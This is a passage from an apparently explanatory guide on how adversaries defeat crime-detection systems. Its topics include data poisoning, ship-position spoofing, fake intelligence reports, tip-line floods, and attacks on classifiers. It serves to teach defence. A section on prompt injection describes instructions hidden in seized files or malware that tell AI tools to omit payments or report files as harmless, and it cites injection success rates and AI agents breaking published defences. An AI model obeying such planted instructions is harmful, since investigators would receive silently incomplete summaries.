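But residents' reports also let an adversary manipulate the records. Suppose the records correctly show 50 crimes in each district, and someone who wants fewer patrols in A files 25 false reports about B. A's share of the patrols falls from 50% to 40%. Over the next 100 days the officer discovers 20 crimes in A and 30 in B, at the same rate as before. If the police then find and delete all 25 false reports, the records show 70 crimes in A and 80 in B, and A gets only 47% of the patrols. A third of the shift remains because the officer, sent to B more often, discovered more real crimes there. Cleaning up after false reports therefore also means rechecking the records that patrols produced while the reports were in use.

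Misrecording by police can do the same damage as an outside adversary. Officers mistype addresses, and merging two databases can count one crime twice. Some misrecording is deliberate. Ferguson cites an outside audit of New York police statistics from 2013, which confirmed that staff had manipulated figures and found weak points in the department's methods for catching it. An officer who records a burglary as something minor to improve the month's figures also changes the forecast, though probably without thinking about it. If two districts each have 100 burglaries and one records only 70, its share of recorded burglaries falls from 50% to 41%. An outsider would have to invent 43 burglaries in the other district to get the same result. The New York evidence is old, but the temptation probably exists wherever a force judges its commanders by recorded crime.

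### Checking records before they train a model

Every training record needs a note of who supplied it, who labelled it, and whether anyone has changed it since. For crime records, the note should also show whether a resident reported the crime or a patrol discovered it. The analyst can then look for a supplier who contributes a suspicious share of one category, such as the spammer who supplied half of the votes about himself.

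Labels from outside sources need the same checks. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus services. The attacker sends a service slightly altered files that it misjudges, and companies that collect its verdicts then train their detectors on the mistakes. The attacker doesn't need access to those companies' systems or knowledge of their models, and aims to keep the models' overall test scores high so that nobody investigates. A bank that trains on fraud labels bought from a vendor may be vulnerable to a similar attack.

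A web address is weak evidence of origin because the content behind it can change. *SAGE* (2026) cites research showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a very large image dataset by buying expired web domains to which it pointed. (False pages can also mislead an analyst who reads them, which calls for different checks.)

Some people, including police, poison images for good reasons. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes Silverer, a prototype that adds a subtle pattern to a photograph before its owner posts it. If a criminal then trains an image generator on the photograph to make deepfakes of that person, the generator learns to reproduce the pattern instead. The police compare the tool to a speed bump and expect people to find ways around it. If such tools become common, police forces that collect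 training images from the web will probably pick up some altered photographs.

Once the origins are clear, an outlier test can flag records unlike others of their kind. Paudice and colleagues built one from emails whose labels they could trust. They separated these into spam and legitimate mail, measured how far each email was from others in its class, and set a limit for each class that 99% of its emails met. They then removed any new training email that exceeded the limit for its class. The table shows the share of test emails the filter misclassified after poisoned examples equal to 20% of the training set were added.

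| Training data | Error without the outlier test | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Examples designed to do the most damage | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Genuine emails with the wrong label | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The outlier test undid about 95% of the harm from the designed examples but less than half of the harm from wrong labels. The designed examples worked by being extreme, which made them easy to detect, but a mislabelled email is still a real email, so it looks much like the rest.

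*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports attacks that get past existing defences in models that predict a number, such as a risk score. The attacker accepts a weaker effect to lower the risk of detection, because a defender who notices the attack may discard the whole training set. *SAGE* points to another method, in which the adversary slightly alters a record's content but leaves its correct label in place, so a check for wrong labels finds nothing. Outlier tests are still worth running because they limit what an adversary can do with each record.

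Outlier filters need more care with crime than with spam because new kinds of fraud are often outliers. A filter that removes 1% of genuine records would discard about 10,000 payments out of a million, possibly including the first examples of a new fraud that the model most needs to learn. Sending outliers to a reviewer is safer than deleting them automatically.

The outlier test also depends on the quality of its trusted records, and an adversary who corrupts those can corrupt the test. Paudice and colleagues used 200 trusted emails to clean a training set of 200, but a provider with that many trusted emails could have trained on them alone. The method becomes worthwhile when a small trusted set can clean a much larger one. In crime detection the trusted set can't be a plain random sample, because 1,000 of the bank's million payments would include only about one fraud. Analysts have to add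 enough cases of each rare crime and label them using outside evidence, such as a court's verdict. They also have to let very few people edit these records.

The analyst can also use the trusted set to check a new batch of data, by training the model with and without the batch and comparing recall on the trusted cases for each type of crime. Earlier researchers did this for each training example separately, which Paudice and colleagues describe as effective against some attacks but very computationally demanding. Leaving out one supplier at a time takes much less computation. A bank with 40 suppliers and a million training examples needs 40 extra training runs instead of a million. If recall for one crime drops only when a certain supplier's records are included, the analyst knows which records to inspect. The comparison won't reveal a hidden trigger unless the trusted cases happen to contain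 it.

Waiting before retraining helps because labels become more accurate over time. Suppose cardholders dispute 30% of undetected frauds within two weeks and 80% within ten (again, invented figures). A model retrained after two weeks learns 70% of these frauds as ordinary payments, compared with 20% after ten weeks. Delay also gives staff longer to inspect the data. Anthropic notes that this favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the inspection starts.

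The delay leaves the model untrained on new tricks for eight more weeks. A bank can reduce this problem by adding confirmed frauds at once and holding back only the payments labelled ordinary, though it then has to check that the fraud complaints are genuine. Delay helps much less with money laundering, because a payment that is mislabelled after two weeks will usually still be mislabelled a year later.

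## Checking open-source material before relying on it

Open-source material is the easiest input to a detection system to manipulate, because posts, advertisements, ship positions and tips from the public all arrive in the form their authors chose. An adversary can alter this material just by publishing something, whereas poisoning a bank's training data requires getting false records past the bank. Analysts also often have to start by working out who produced the material, while someone inside a bank at least knows who made each entry.

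### How one claim comes to look like several

Analysts are right to trust a claim more when several sources make it, provided those sources are unrelated. *Evidence Poisoning*, Dekens's 2026 guide for investigators, describes how a single claim can spread until it appears to have several sources. People repost it or share a screenshot without a link, so nobody can check the original. A website turns the post into an article, and other sites rewrite the article. Each translation drops some of the doubt in the first version. Someone saves a false page in a web archive, and the archive link makes it look official. Dekens's cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate how copies can mislead analysts but not how often they do.

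AI summaries make the copying harder to see. An analyst who asks a search assistant about a suspect may get a sentence beginning "several sources report", with no sign that all of them repeat one anonymous post. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that propaganda works only on people who see it, whereas planted material can reach an analyst through an AI tool even if the analyst never sees the original page. His examples include the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that has placed manipulated content on the open web, including some language editions of Wikipedia. Search tools may retrieve that content, and language models may be trained on it. The placement is well documented, but its effect on any particular investigation is much harder to establish.

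### Invented people and generated reports

False identities are an old trick. In January 2021, Google's threat analysts reported that government-backed hackers had created fake accounts and blog posts to target security researchers. Language models have since made such material easier to produce, because one person can now give dozens of invented experts a writing style and a history of posts.

An experiment from the same year tested whether professionals could recognise generated reports. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security news, technical reports and records of software flaws. They made 56 fakes by giving the model the first sentence of each of 56 genuine texts to continue. Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28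 genuine and 28 generated texts. Nobody saw both a genuine text and the fake made from it.

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 |
| Generated texts | 220 | 60 |

The professionals accepted 79% of the fakes and 74% of the genuine texts. They were right in 266 of 560 judgements (47.5%), about what guessing would produce. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its own counts.) With only ten people, the five-point gap in acceptance could easily be chance, so the experiment suggests that they trusted most of what they read, not that the fakes were more convincing.

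The task was also harder than an analyst's normal work because participants couldn't use a search engine. One generated text described APT41, a Chinese state hacking group, as Russian, a mistake that a quick search would have exposed. The result is good evidence that expert readers can't rely on how a report sounds, but much weaker evidence of how they would do with time to check.

Software can pick up the same errors. Ranade and colleagues ran a fake report about the SolarWinds hack, a major breach discovered in 2020, through a program that extracts facts for a database. A database query about the hack then returned invented attack methods alongside the real ones.

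Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, later got a similar result with a different language model, small enough to run on a personal computer. They showed 50 genuine and 50 generated texts to 11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals, who averaged 49.95% correct. These participants were more suspicious than the earlier group and accepted only 57% of the fakes, but they also rejected 43% of the genuine texts, so their suspicion didn't help. The researchers had picked the most realistic fakes, which probably lowered the scores.

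Some software did better on the same texts. Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, classified 87% and 85% of them correctly, but ChatGPT 4o got only 52% right. The researchers' own detector caught all 50 fakes but also flagged 32% of the genuine texts. If 10 reports in 1,000 were fake, a detector with those error rates would flag all 10 and about 317 genuine reports, so only 3% of its alerts would be right. Detecting generated text also doesn't establish whether a report is true, because honest people use AI to write and false reports can be written without it.

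Checking the credibility of a source is more promising than looking for signs of falsehood in the writing. *AuthRank* (2025) tested a system that answers questions from a collection of about 300 excerpts and gives more weight to credible sources. For each of five questions about hacking groups, the researchers planted ten false passages. One set claimed that the group Cozy Bear worked for China, but the system gave more weight to Wikipedia and answered correctly. The other questions went the same way, with one exception. Five questions are too few to give a success rate. The method also depends on the trusted source being free of false material, and the Pravda network's work on Wikipedia puts that in some doubt.

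### False ship positions

Each ship supplies its own tracking data, although the data look more objective than a blog post. International rules require ships over 300 gross tons and all passenger ships to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The transponder broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, speed and course to other ships, coastal stations and satellites. The position normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver. Civilian GPS signals usually have no encryption or proof of origin, and AIS does not check the reported position against the ship's real one.

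A false position can therefore have two causes. Someone on shore or in an aircraft may transmit counterfeit GPS signals, so that every ship in the area unknowingly broadcasts a wrong position. Or a crew may falsify its own ship's broadcast, which *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) calls self-spoofing.

A crew with something to hide can broadcast a false track instead of switching the transponder off. Insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign, and a tanker carrying sanctioned oil still needs both. People at the loading port can see the ship for themselves, so the deception works mainly on distant regulators and the automated systems they use.

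The tanker *Skipper*, which the US Coast Guard boarded on 10 December 2025, broadcast false positions of both kinds within a day. According to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), outside interference on 5 July made the ship appear to circle at an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. A few hours later, its operators probably began broadcasting a false track. A radar satellite passed over the broadcast position at 02:39 the next morning and recorded no ship there, although a tanker 333 metres long should have shown up clearly. The tracking service TankerTrackers.com placed the *Skipper* at Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July, while its broadcasts showed it heading towards Iraqi waters.

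From 27 October to 8 December the ship appeared to drift off Guyana. Satellite photographs contradicted this too, and *The New York Times* published an image of the ship at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November. An analyst at the trade-data company Kpler, whom Scientific American interviewed, also concluded from satellite images that the ship was near Venezuela.

Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they can detect a large steel hull at night or through cloud. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, but their images make it easier to identify a ship. An empty patch of sea on a radar image shows that the ship's broadcast position was false at that moment, but not where the ship had gone, which is why the sighting at Kharg Island mattered.

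Radar may miss a ship once because of an error, so Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks vessels, automatically searches for ships over 80 metres long that radar repeatedly fails to find at their stated positions. In one analysis, it flagged four tankers. SkyTruth lists illegal fishing as one reason for broadcasting a false position, but this check is less useful against fishing boats because many are much shorter than 80 metres.

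Satellite images can also reveal a meeting between ships at sea. gCaptain's *Sanctions seizures and the limits of maritime visibility* describes a cargo transfer off Malaysia in October 2025 between the gas carrier *CCH Gas* and a ship under US sanctions. During the five-day transfer, *CCH Gas* broadcast a position elsewhere in Malaysian waters. The account relies on SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images and ship-tracking data, so an investigator would want to see the images.

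Most ships are not under a satellite at any given moment, so analysts also look for movements that no ship could make. Raymaker and colleagues did this for more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flagged a reported position if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, was on land, or implied a speed above 60 knots. They counted an episode only when at least 70% of the positions in half an hour were flagged, then looked for other ships with the same problem in the same place.

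This identified 31 areas of repeated disturbance, of which 22 had strong evidence of false GPS signals. Outside reports confirmed 13 of those. The ships affected had usually done nothing wrong. Off Sochi, for example, a cruise ship with room for 1,699 people appeared to sail in circles. An automated system that treated an impossible track as a sign of guilt would have flagged the ship.

Raymaker and colleagues also found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably falsified their own positions. The lower figure comes from the half-hour rule, while the higher one includes ships with even one position that broke a rule. One of the vessels, the tanker *Hyperion*, appeared to be inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route had normal tracks. The range is too wide to say how common the practice is, but even the lower figure shows that it isn't confined to one or two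 famous ships.

False alarms are a problem here too. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships. But 0.1% of 367,000 ships is 367, which is more than the highest estimate for sanctioned ships. The table lists ways to tell the main explanations apart.

| Cause | Other ships nearby | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside interference | The same false pattern at the same time | Reports of interference in the area |
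| A crew falsifying its position | Normal tracks | Satellite images of the stated position |
| A faulty transponder | Normal tracks | Frequent errors under an unchanged name and flag |
| Two ships using one identity number | Normal tracks | Changes of name, call sign or flag |

These checks narrow the possibilities but don't prove who was responsible. For instance, someone else may be using a sanctioned ship's number. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, also looked for groups of ships that jumped together and concluded that AIS data alone isn't enough to determine who caused a false position. They found that gaps in the data could still pass their filters in busy waters.

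A careful crew can fake a track with no impossible movements. A track that shows a ship drifting slowly offshore breaks none of the three rules, so the analyst has to compare it with data the crew can't alter.

### Advertisements that avoid the expected words

Someone selling illegal goods online has to hide them from the platform while still letting buyers find them. Changing the wording of the listing often achieves both. eBay has banned ivory sales since 2009, but researchers at the University of Kent later found sellers on its British site describing ivory as cattle bone. The researchers recognised the ivory from the photographs.

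A keyword filter misses such an advertisement because the banned word isn't there. A text classifier may miss it too, because the advertisements it was trained on used the older wording. Adding "bone" to the list would catch the sellers but also flag people who sell actual bone, and the sellers could switch to another word. There is a limit to how often they can switch, because each change risks losing customers who don't know the new term. Investigators can learn new terms from buyers' searches and messages, where they have lawful access to them.

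To test a filter, the analyst needs illegal advertisements found without using its keywords. Possible sources are photographs, test purchases and the accounts of convicted sellers. If investigators confirm 200 illegal advertisements this way and the filter flags 70, its recall is 35%. If they had collected the sample by searching for the filter's keywords, recall would have been close to 100% no matter how many sellers had changed their wording.

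### False reports to tip lines

At the end of May 2020, Dallas police asked the public to send in videos of illegal activity at protests through a police app. Fans of Korean pop music sent videos of their favourite singers instead, and the app went offline. The police attributed the outage to technical difficulties, so the fans may not have caused it, but anyone looking for genuine reports would still have had to sort through the fans' videos.

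At three minutes each, the 10,000 invented reports in the earlier example would take reviewers 500 hours to read, or more than six days for ten people working eight-hour shifts. If 40 genuine reports are scattered among them at random, reviewers would reach them after about three days on average.

Grouping similar reports can save most of that time. If 9,500 of the false reports reuse a handful of texts or videos, reviewers can read a few from each group and then the remaining 540, which takes ten people about three hours. They shouldn't delete the groups unread, because real witnesses to the same event may use the same words. But language models make it easy to word every false report differently. Reviewers then have to rely on other signs, such as when the reports arrived and whether they contain details someone can check quickly. Requiring an account would slow a flood of reports, but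 it would also put off informants with good reason to stay anonymous.

A few believable false reports can do more harm than thousands of implausible ones. Dekens imagines several online accounts describing a suspect with a red backpack after an incident at a station. Others repeat the detail, and people start looking for the backpack although nobody saw one. Before treating ten such reports as ten witnesses, a reviewer should ask each person where they were and whether they had already read about the suspect online.

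### Instructions hidden in files and web pages

When police use AI to read case files, as in Cape May County, an adversary can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in the material for a language model to follow as an instruction.

Instructions planted in a document can work because a language model receives the analyst's request and the document as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but models don't do so reliably. Suppose an analyst asks for every payment mentioned on a seized laptop, and one file contains a sentence telling AI tools to leave out payments to a certain company. A model that follows that sentence will produce a summary that reads well but omits those payments. Unlike a false report, the sentence doesn't have to persuade anyone, and it can work even if a person who opens the file can't see it.

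By 2025, people had begun planting instructions for AI tools in the material those tools read. In June of that year, the security company Check Point described malware containing text that instructed AI analysis tools to report it as harmless. The attempt failed against the models Check Point tested. The same month, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that a specially written email could have made Microsoft's office assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the fault and said it knew of no customers affected. In July, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers telling AI reviewers to praise them. Hershkovitz's 2026 study includes systems that retrieve documents for a language model among the targets for planted material, but it mainly covers false data, not hidden commands.

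None of these incidents involved police, but that is little reassurance, because a force might never find out that its software had left out a file, and might not announce it if it did. The malware case is the closest comparison, since its author knew that an investigator's tools would probably read the file. A suspect can expect the same of his own laptop and may have written or edited anything on it, so an analyst should consider seized files at least as exposed to manipulation as web pages.

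The analyst can use a copy of a closed case to test whether misleading instructions in the files cause the model to miss evidence. The analyst chooses 100 files that contain relevant evidence, adds misleading instructions to some of them, and counts how many relevant items the model reports with and without the additions. The model should give the file and passage behind every statement so that a person can check it. To find what the model left out, the analyst needs a separate search, such as an ordinary text search for names and account numbers, plus a person to read a sample of the files. The analyst should also compare the text the software extracts with what appears on the screen, because a difference may reveal hidden instructions.

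### Tracing ten articles to one post

The analyst checks a claim in five steps. They trace it to its first publication, count its independent origins, compare it with a source that its subject cannot add to or alter, keep a dated copy of the material, and record how confident they are and why. An invented case shows how this works.

A monitoring tool flags a haulage company because ten articles say its warehouse received stolen cars on three nights in March. An AI summary says "multiple outlets" have reported the thefts. The analyst treats the summary as a lead and opens all ten articles to see what each one relied on.

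| Articles | What they relied on |
|---|---|
| 1 regional news site, the earliest | A screenshot of a social media post |
| 2 blogs | The same screenshot |
| 4 other news sites | The regional site's article |
| 2 foreign-language sites | Translations of that article |
| 1 AI-written round-up | Three of the articles above |

All ten articles lead back to one post. The analyst finds it by searching for a distinctive phrase and an earlier copy of the picture, and sees that it was published by an anonymous account that was two days old. It is the earliest version anyone can find but may not be the first, because its author could have copied it from a private group or a deleted page. The analyst checks whether the writer of any article spoke to a witness, obtained a document or visited the warehouse. None did, so the ten articles have only one independent origin.

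The difference this makes can be large. Suppose the analyst had put the chance that the company handles stolen cars at 5% before seeing the articles, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose too that a post like this is twice as likely to appear if the allegation is true as if it is false. Each independent origin then doubles the odds:

odds after reading = (1/19) × 2ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of independent origins. With one origin the odds are 2 to 19, or a probability of about 10%. If the analyst wrongly counted ten, the odds would be 1,024 to 19, or about 98%. The same post would have turned a weak suspicion into near certainty.

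The claim could still be true despite its single origin, because a genuine whistleblower is often the only source. The analyst therefore compares it with records that the company doesn't control. The company register is a poor choice because companies usually supply their own entries. The port's gate cameras are better, and they show no lorries going to the warehouse on two of the three nights. That contradicts part of the post unless there is another way in, which the analyst should check. A statement from the company's manager would be worth recording, but neither that nor a statement from a rival who might have written the post would be an independent check.

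The analyst keeps a copy of the post and each article, with the web address, account name, date and time of capture, and the surrounding replies. It's worth making these copies as soon as the material turns up, because the author may delete the post once someone starts asking questions. The analyst also records a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file is altered. A colleague should hold a dated list of the hashes so that others can check that the copies are unchanged without relying on the analyst's word.

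Dekens recommends separately grading the source's reliability from A to E and the claim's credibility from 1 to 5. The anonymous post would get D4, with D for an anonymous or unreliable source and 4 for a doubtful claim with serious gaps or contradictions. The analyst's note might read: "I have high confidence that ten articles repeat one anonymous post, but low confidence that the warehouse received stolen cars. Gate records contradict two of the three dates. A witness with original photographs would change this assessment." The next reader can then see what the company is accused of, how weak the evidence is, and what further evidence to look for.

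Nobody can check every post a monitoring tool scans this thoroughly. Software can group near-identical articles and put them in date order, but it will miss a thoroughly rewritten claim, and it can't tell whether two unfamiliar sources are the same person. The full procedure is worth the time before anyone acts on a claim, for example by stopping a ship, freezing an account or adding a name to a watchlist.

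## Choosing defences and knowing their limits

Once tests have shown which changes get past a detection system, the defender has to decide what to spend on stopping them. The defender first needs to identify which adversary each defence is for. Restricting access to the label database will not stop a driver from using a false plate, and training a model to resist altered pictures will not stop an employee from deleting a watchlist entry. The table compares the main options, based on judgements about typical systems.

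| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over who can write data | Tampering with labels and lists | People whose data the system must accept | Slower corrections | Long use in computer security, little measurement in crime detection |
| Features that are costly to fake | Cheap disguises | Well-funded offenders | Fewer usable features, possible unfairness | Simulated card fraud |
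| Adversarial training | The changes used in training | Other changes | Computing time, more errors on ordinary cases | Many laboratory tests |
| Several models or sources | Tricks that fool only one | Tricks that fool all | More false alerts | Weak for similar models, better for independent sources |
| Limits on probing | Learning by trial and error | Offenders with many accounts, insiders | Less explanation for honest customers | Tests on malware and language models |
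| Randomised checks | Any certainty of avoiding review | Most single crimes | Reviewers' time | Mostly arithmetic |
| Ordinary security outside the model | Stolen models, hijacked accounts | False data sent through normal channels | Staff time | Long use in computer security |

### Access and features

Removing unnecessary access is usually the cheapest defence against poisoning. Suppose 200 bank employees can edit fraud labels, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a bribe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If the bank limits access to the ten who need it, the chance falls to 1%. Requiring a second person to approve changes to a watchlist would force a corrupt employee to find an accomplice.

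Fatima, in *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers, recommends strict vetting of imported data and notes that finding and removing harmful records can require expensive computing. Fatima thinks small organisations are more exposed because they rely on other people's data and may have weaker security. Fatima also considers ordinary measures essential, such as fixing known software flaws and paying people to attack the system, which make it harder to steal a copy of the model.

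Access controls can't stop a card thief from typing false details into a payment form. For inputs like these, the defender can rely more on features that are hard to fake. In the card-fraud simulation by Lunghi and colleagues, one type of model let through little extra fraud when the attacker couldn't alter the payment history.

In *The Algorithm Game*, a legal study of how people game automated decisions, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe how designers can respond by switching to factors that are harder to change. Taken too far, this becomes unfair. A system that relied on age or birthplace, for example, would flag honest people for something they can't change. It is better to use features that the crime itself makes hard to avoid, such as where the goods must arrive or where the money must end up.

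### Adversarial training as a two-step problem

In adversarial training, the developer first searches for the allowed change to each training case that makes the current model most wrong. The developer then adjusts the model to classify the altered cases correctly. The adjusted model has different weak spots, so the developer repeats both steps many times. In symbols, the aim is to find the settings *θ* that solve

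min over *θ* of [ average over cases of ( max over allowed *δ* of loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ) ],

where *x* is a case, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the change, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is.

The choice of which changes to allow matters most here. Suppose a model gives each payment up to 10 points of suspicion for its size and up to 10 for its delivery address. It multiplies the size points by 3 and the address points by 1, adds them, and flags any total of 25 or more. A fraudulent payment with 8 points for each scores 32. The developer assumes that thieves can halve the size points but can't change the address. Training against that change shifts the weights to 1 for size and 3 for address.

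| What the thief changes | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32, flagged | 32, flagged |
| Halves the size points | 20, missed | 28, flagged |
| Halves the address points | 28, flagged | 20, missed |

The new model catches the thief the developer imagined but misses one who rents a nearby delivery address. The old model would have caught that second thief. With equal weights of 2, either disguise would score 24. The bank could then catch both thieves by lowering the threshold to 24, but it would probably flag more honest customers.

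This also explains why adversarial training did well in the Delft laundering experiments, where the model had trained on the same kind of change the attacker used. The developer should therefore take the allowed changes from the threat model and cases investigators have seen, then test the model on changes it did not train on.

### What Google changed in Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied the system Gmail uses to check attachments for malware. After a quick scan for known malware, a model called Magika helps identify the file type so that the system can send the file to a specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, the wrong scanner may examine it and find nothing.

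Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same version, so the researchers had white-box access. By changing 13 bytes (a byte holds roughly one character of text), they made Magika misidentify 90% of files, and the files still worked. With Gmail's permission, they also got one malicious document through Gmail's full system to an account of their own. The 90% figure covers only Magika's mistakes. The test of the full system shows that the attack can succeed, but not how often.

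The researchers then looked for a defence that would work if Gmail used a private version of the model. They assumed an attacker could train substitute models on similar data and test changes on them first.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the private model from a different random start | 35% of attacks succeeded with 10 bytes changed and one substitute; with more substitutes, success approached the white-box rate |
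| Have the private model read different parts of the file | Over 90% succeeded once the attacker had enough substitutes |
| Adversarial training | Resisted small changes, but nearly all attacks succeeded once they exceeded the size used in training |
| Scramble the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them | About 20% succeeded with 50 bytes changed, even with 512 substitutes |

Adversarial training also made the model less accurate on unaltered files. Training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. In a million unaltered files, the model would make 10,000 mistakes without adversarial training, 30,000 after the 10-byte training and more than 100,000 after the 15-byte training. Nasr and colleagues did not pursue adversarial training further.

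The scrambling defence, which Google deployed in Gmail, adds less than a microsecond per file. The researchers published the method, but not the key, the trained model or its training data. The fall from 90% to 20% overstates the effect of scrambling alone, because only the first attacker had the exact model. But scrambling probably accounts for most of the improvement, because an attacker with many substitute models could beat a private model without scrambling almost as easily as the public one.

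Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still defeat the defence by obtaining the key and the model, or by sending enough test files. Changing more bytes may also take an attacker very little effort. The researchers suspect that scrambling works here because file types differ so clearly from one another. Fraudsters try to make their payments look like honest ones, so a bank that scrambled its data might lose much more accuracy. The researchers aimed to stop Magika from being the weakest part of Gmail's defences, which is more realistic than trying to make a model impossible to fool.

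### Several checks, limited attempts and random inspection

A second check helps only if it catches cases the first one misses. If two models each miss 20% of frauds independently, only 4% will get past both. If they miss the same frauds, the second adds nothing. That nearly happened in the experiment by Fok and colleagues, where both models had trained on the same data. A separate source of data is usually more valuable than another model. For example, radar images can show where a ship really is when it broadcasts a false position.

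The second check also produces false alerts. If each model independently flags 1% of 999,000 ordinary payments by mistake, and either can raise an alert, reviewers face about 19,900 false alerts instead of 9,990. Requiring both models to agree would cut these to about 100, but an adversary would then need to fool only one of them.

To limit probing, an operator can cap the number of attempts and give everyone the same refusal, without a score or a reason. The cap matters because attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that a single prompt injection attempt against the language model GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but 20.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts. A cap per card or account is weaker against a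 gang with hundreds of them, so the operator should also look for attempts that share a device or an address.

Some systems add random noise to their scores, but an adversary can average it out. If the noise typically moves a score by 5 points, the average of 100 repeated queries is off by only about half a point. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic distortion, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports better results from this method than from random noise against two attacks that adapt to the defence. A payment system has less need of either method if it reveals only whether an order went through, not a score.

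Randomised checks send some cases to a reviewer whatever their score. In the earlier example of a bank that missed 400 illicit payments, checking a random 1% of unflagged payments would add about 9,900 reviews and pick out only about four of the 400. This is an inefficient way to catch individual frauds, but a gang that makes 100 payments has a 63% chance that at least one is reviewed, and disguising the payments to fool the model cannot lower that chance. The bank could reduce the cost by checking large payments more often than small ones.

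### Defences that failed under attack

A defence that survives its developer's tests may still fail when somebody else attacks it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one leading conference. The developers had claimed that these defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, which hid the model's weak spots without removing them. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. A well-known form of adversarial training didn't rely on this effect and performed as its developers had claimed, but even that model classified only 47% of attacked pictures correctly.

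An auditor can look for signs of the same problem in a vendor's test results. Attackers with full access should do at least as well as those without it, and larger changes should succeed more often than small ones. If random changes succeed where calculated ones fail, the testers probably used a poor attack. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

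The finding is a reason for caution about a promising idea in network security, which is to use simpler models with fewer features. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* compares a simple model that uses 30 features with deeper ones that use all 123 and have had adversarial training. Under the largest changes tested, fewer than 30% of attacks fooled the simple model, while more than half fooled the deeper ones. But the researchers tested only gradient attacks, and they attribute the result partly to the same effect that caused the 2018 failures. Using fewer features may still help, because it leaves an adversary less to alter, though in some tests the model was easier to fool with 12 features than with 30. The simple model needs testing with other attacks before anyone relies on it.

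AI agents have since made such attacks cheaper. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences for image classifiers without human help. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures to alter, and succeeded if the defended model's accuracy fell by more than half. Together, the agents broke 37% of the defences in real research code and 87% of those rewritten as teaching exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the defences in research code. The paper's first version (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) put the running cost at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

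These agents had the defence's code, which an offender attacking a bank usually lacks, and research code differs from a working bank system. Still, their models are more than a year old, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised white-box attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods. Defences that are safe only because breaking them takes expert labour may not stay safe for long.

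*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that most developers of defences for language models no longer test them against strong attackers who adapt to the defence. Such defences can also make a system unusable. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave AI agents 97 tasks and found that models trained to resist planted instructions ran out of time on 99% of them, compared with 13% for undefended models. Simple attacks still often succeeded against the trained models. A police force that buys such a defence for software that reads case files should therefore measure how much ordinary work the software still completes.

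### How much to keep secret

Police forces and companies often refuse to explain their systems because offenders could use the explanation. The danger is real for some facts. A launderer who knows a bank's threshold can stay just below it, and publishing the model that Gmail used gave the researchers white-box access. Bambauer and Zarsky count secrecy among the designer's countermoves, along with collecting more data, making the model more complex and changing it quickly. They also say that gaming makes decisions less accurate but gives people some control over how others judge them. Some groups are less able or willing to game a system than others, so both the gaming and the response to it can be unfair.

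Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that officials and companies exaggerate the danger that people will game an algorithm once it is disclosed. Most people can't reach the model or the stored data, so they can only change the behaviour that the data record. Disclosure then does harm only if a feature is loosely tied to what the decision maker wants to know, people can change it easily, and the change leads to a wrong decision. A driver who buys insurance after learning that cameras check for it has reacted to the system, but nobody would want to prevent that. They add that disclosure can be partial, and that an organisation can build a system that is harder to game instead of hiding a weak one. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that the gaming argument sometimes seemed to be an excuse for avoiding a debate about trade secrets.

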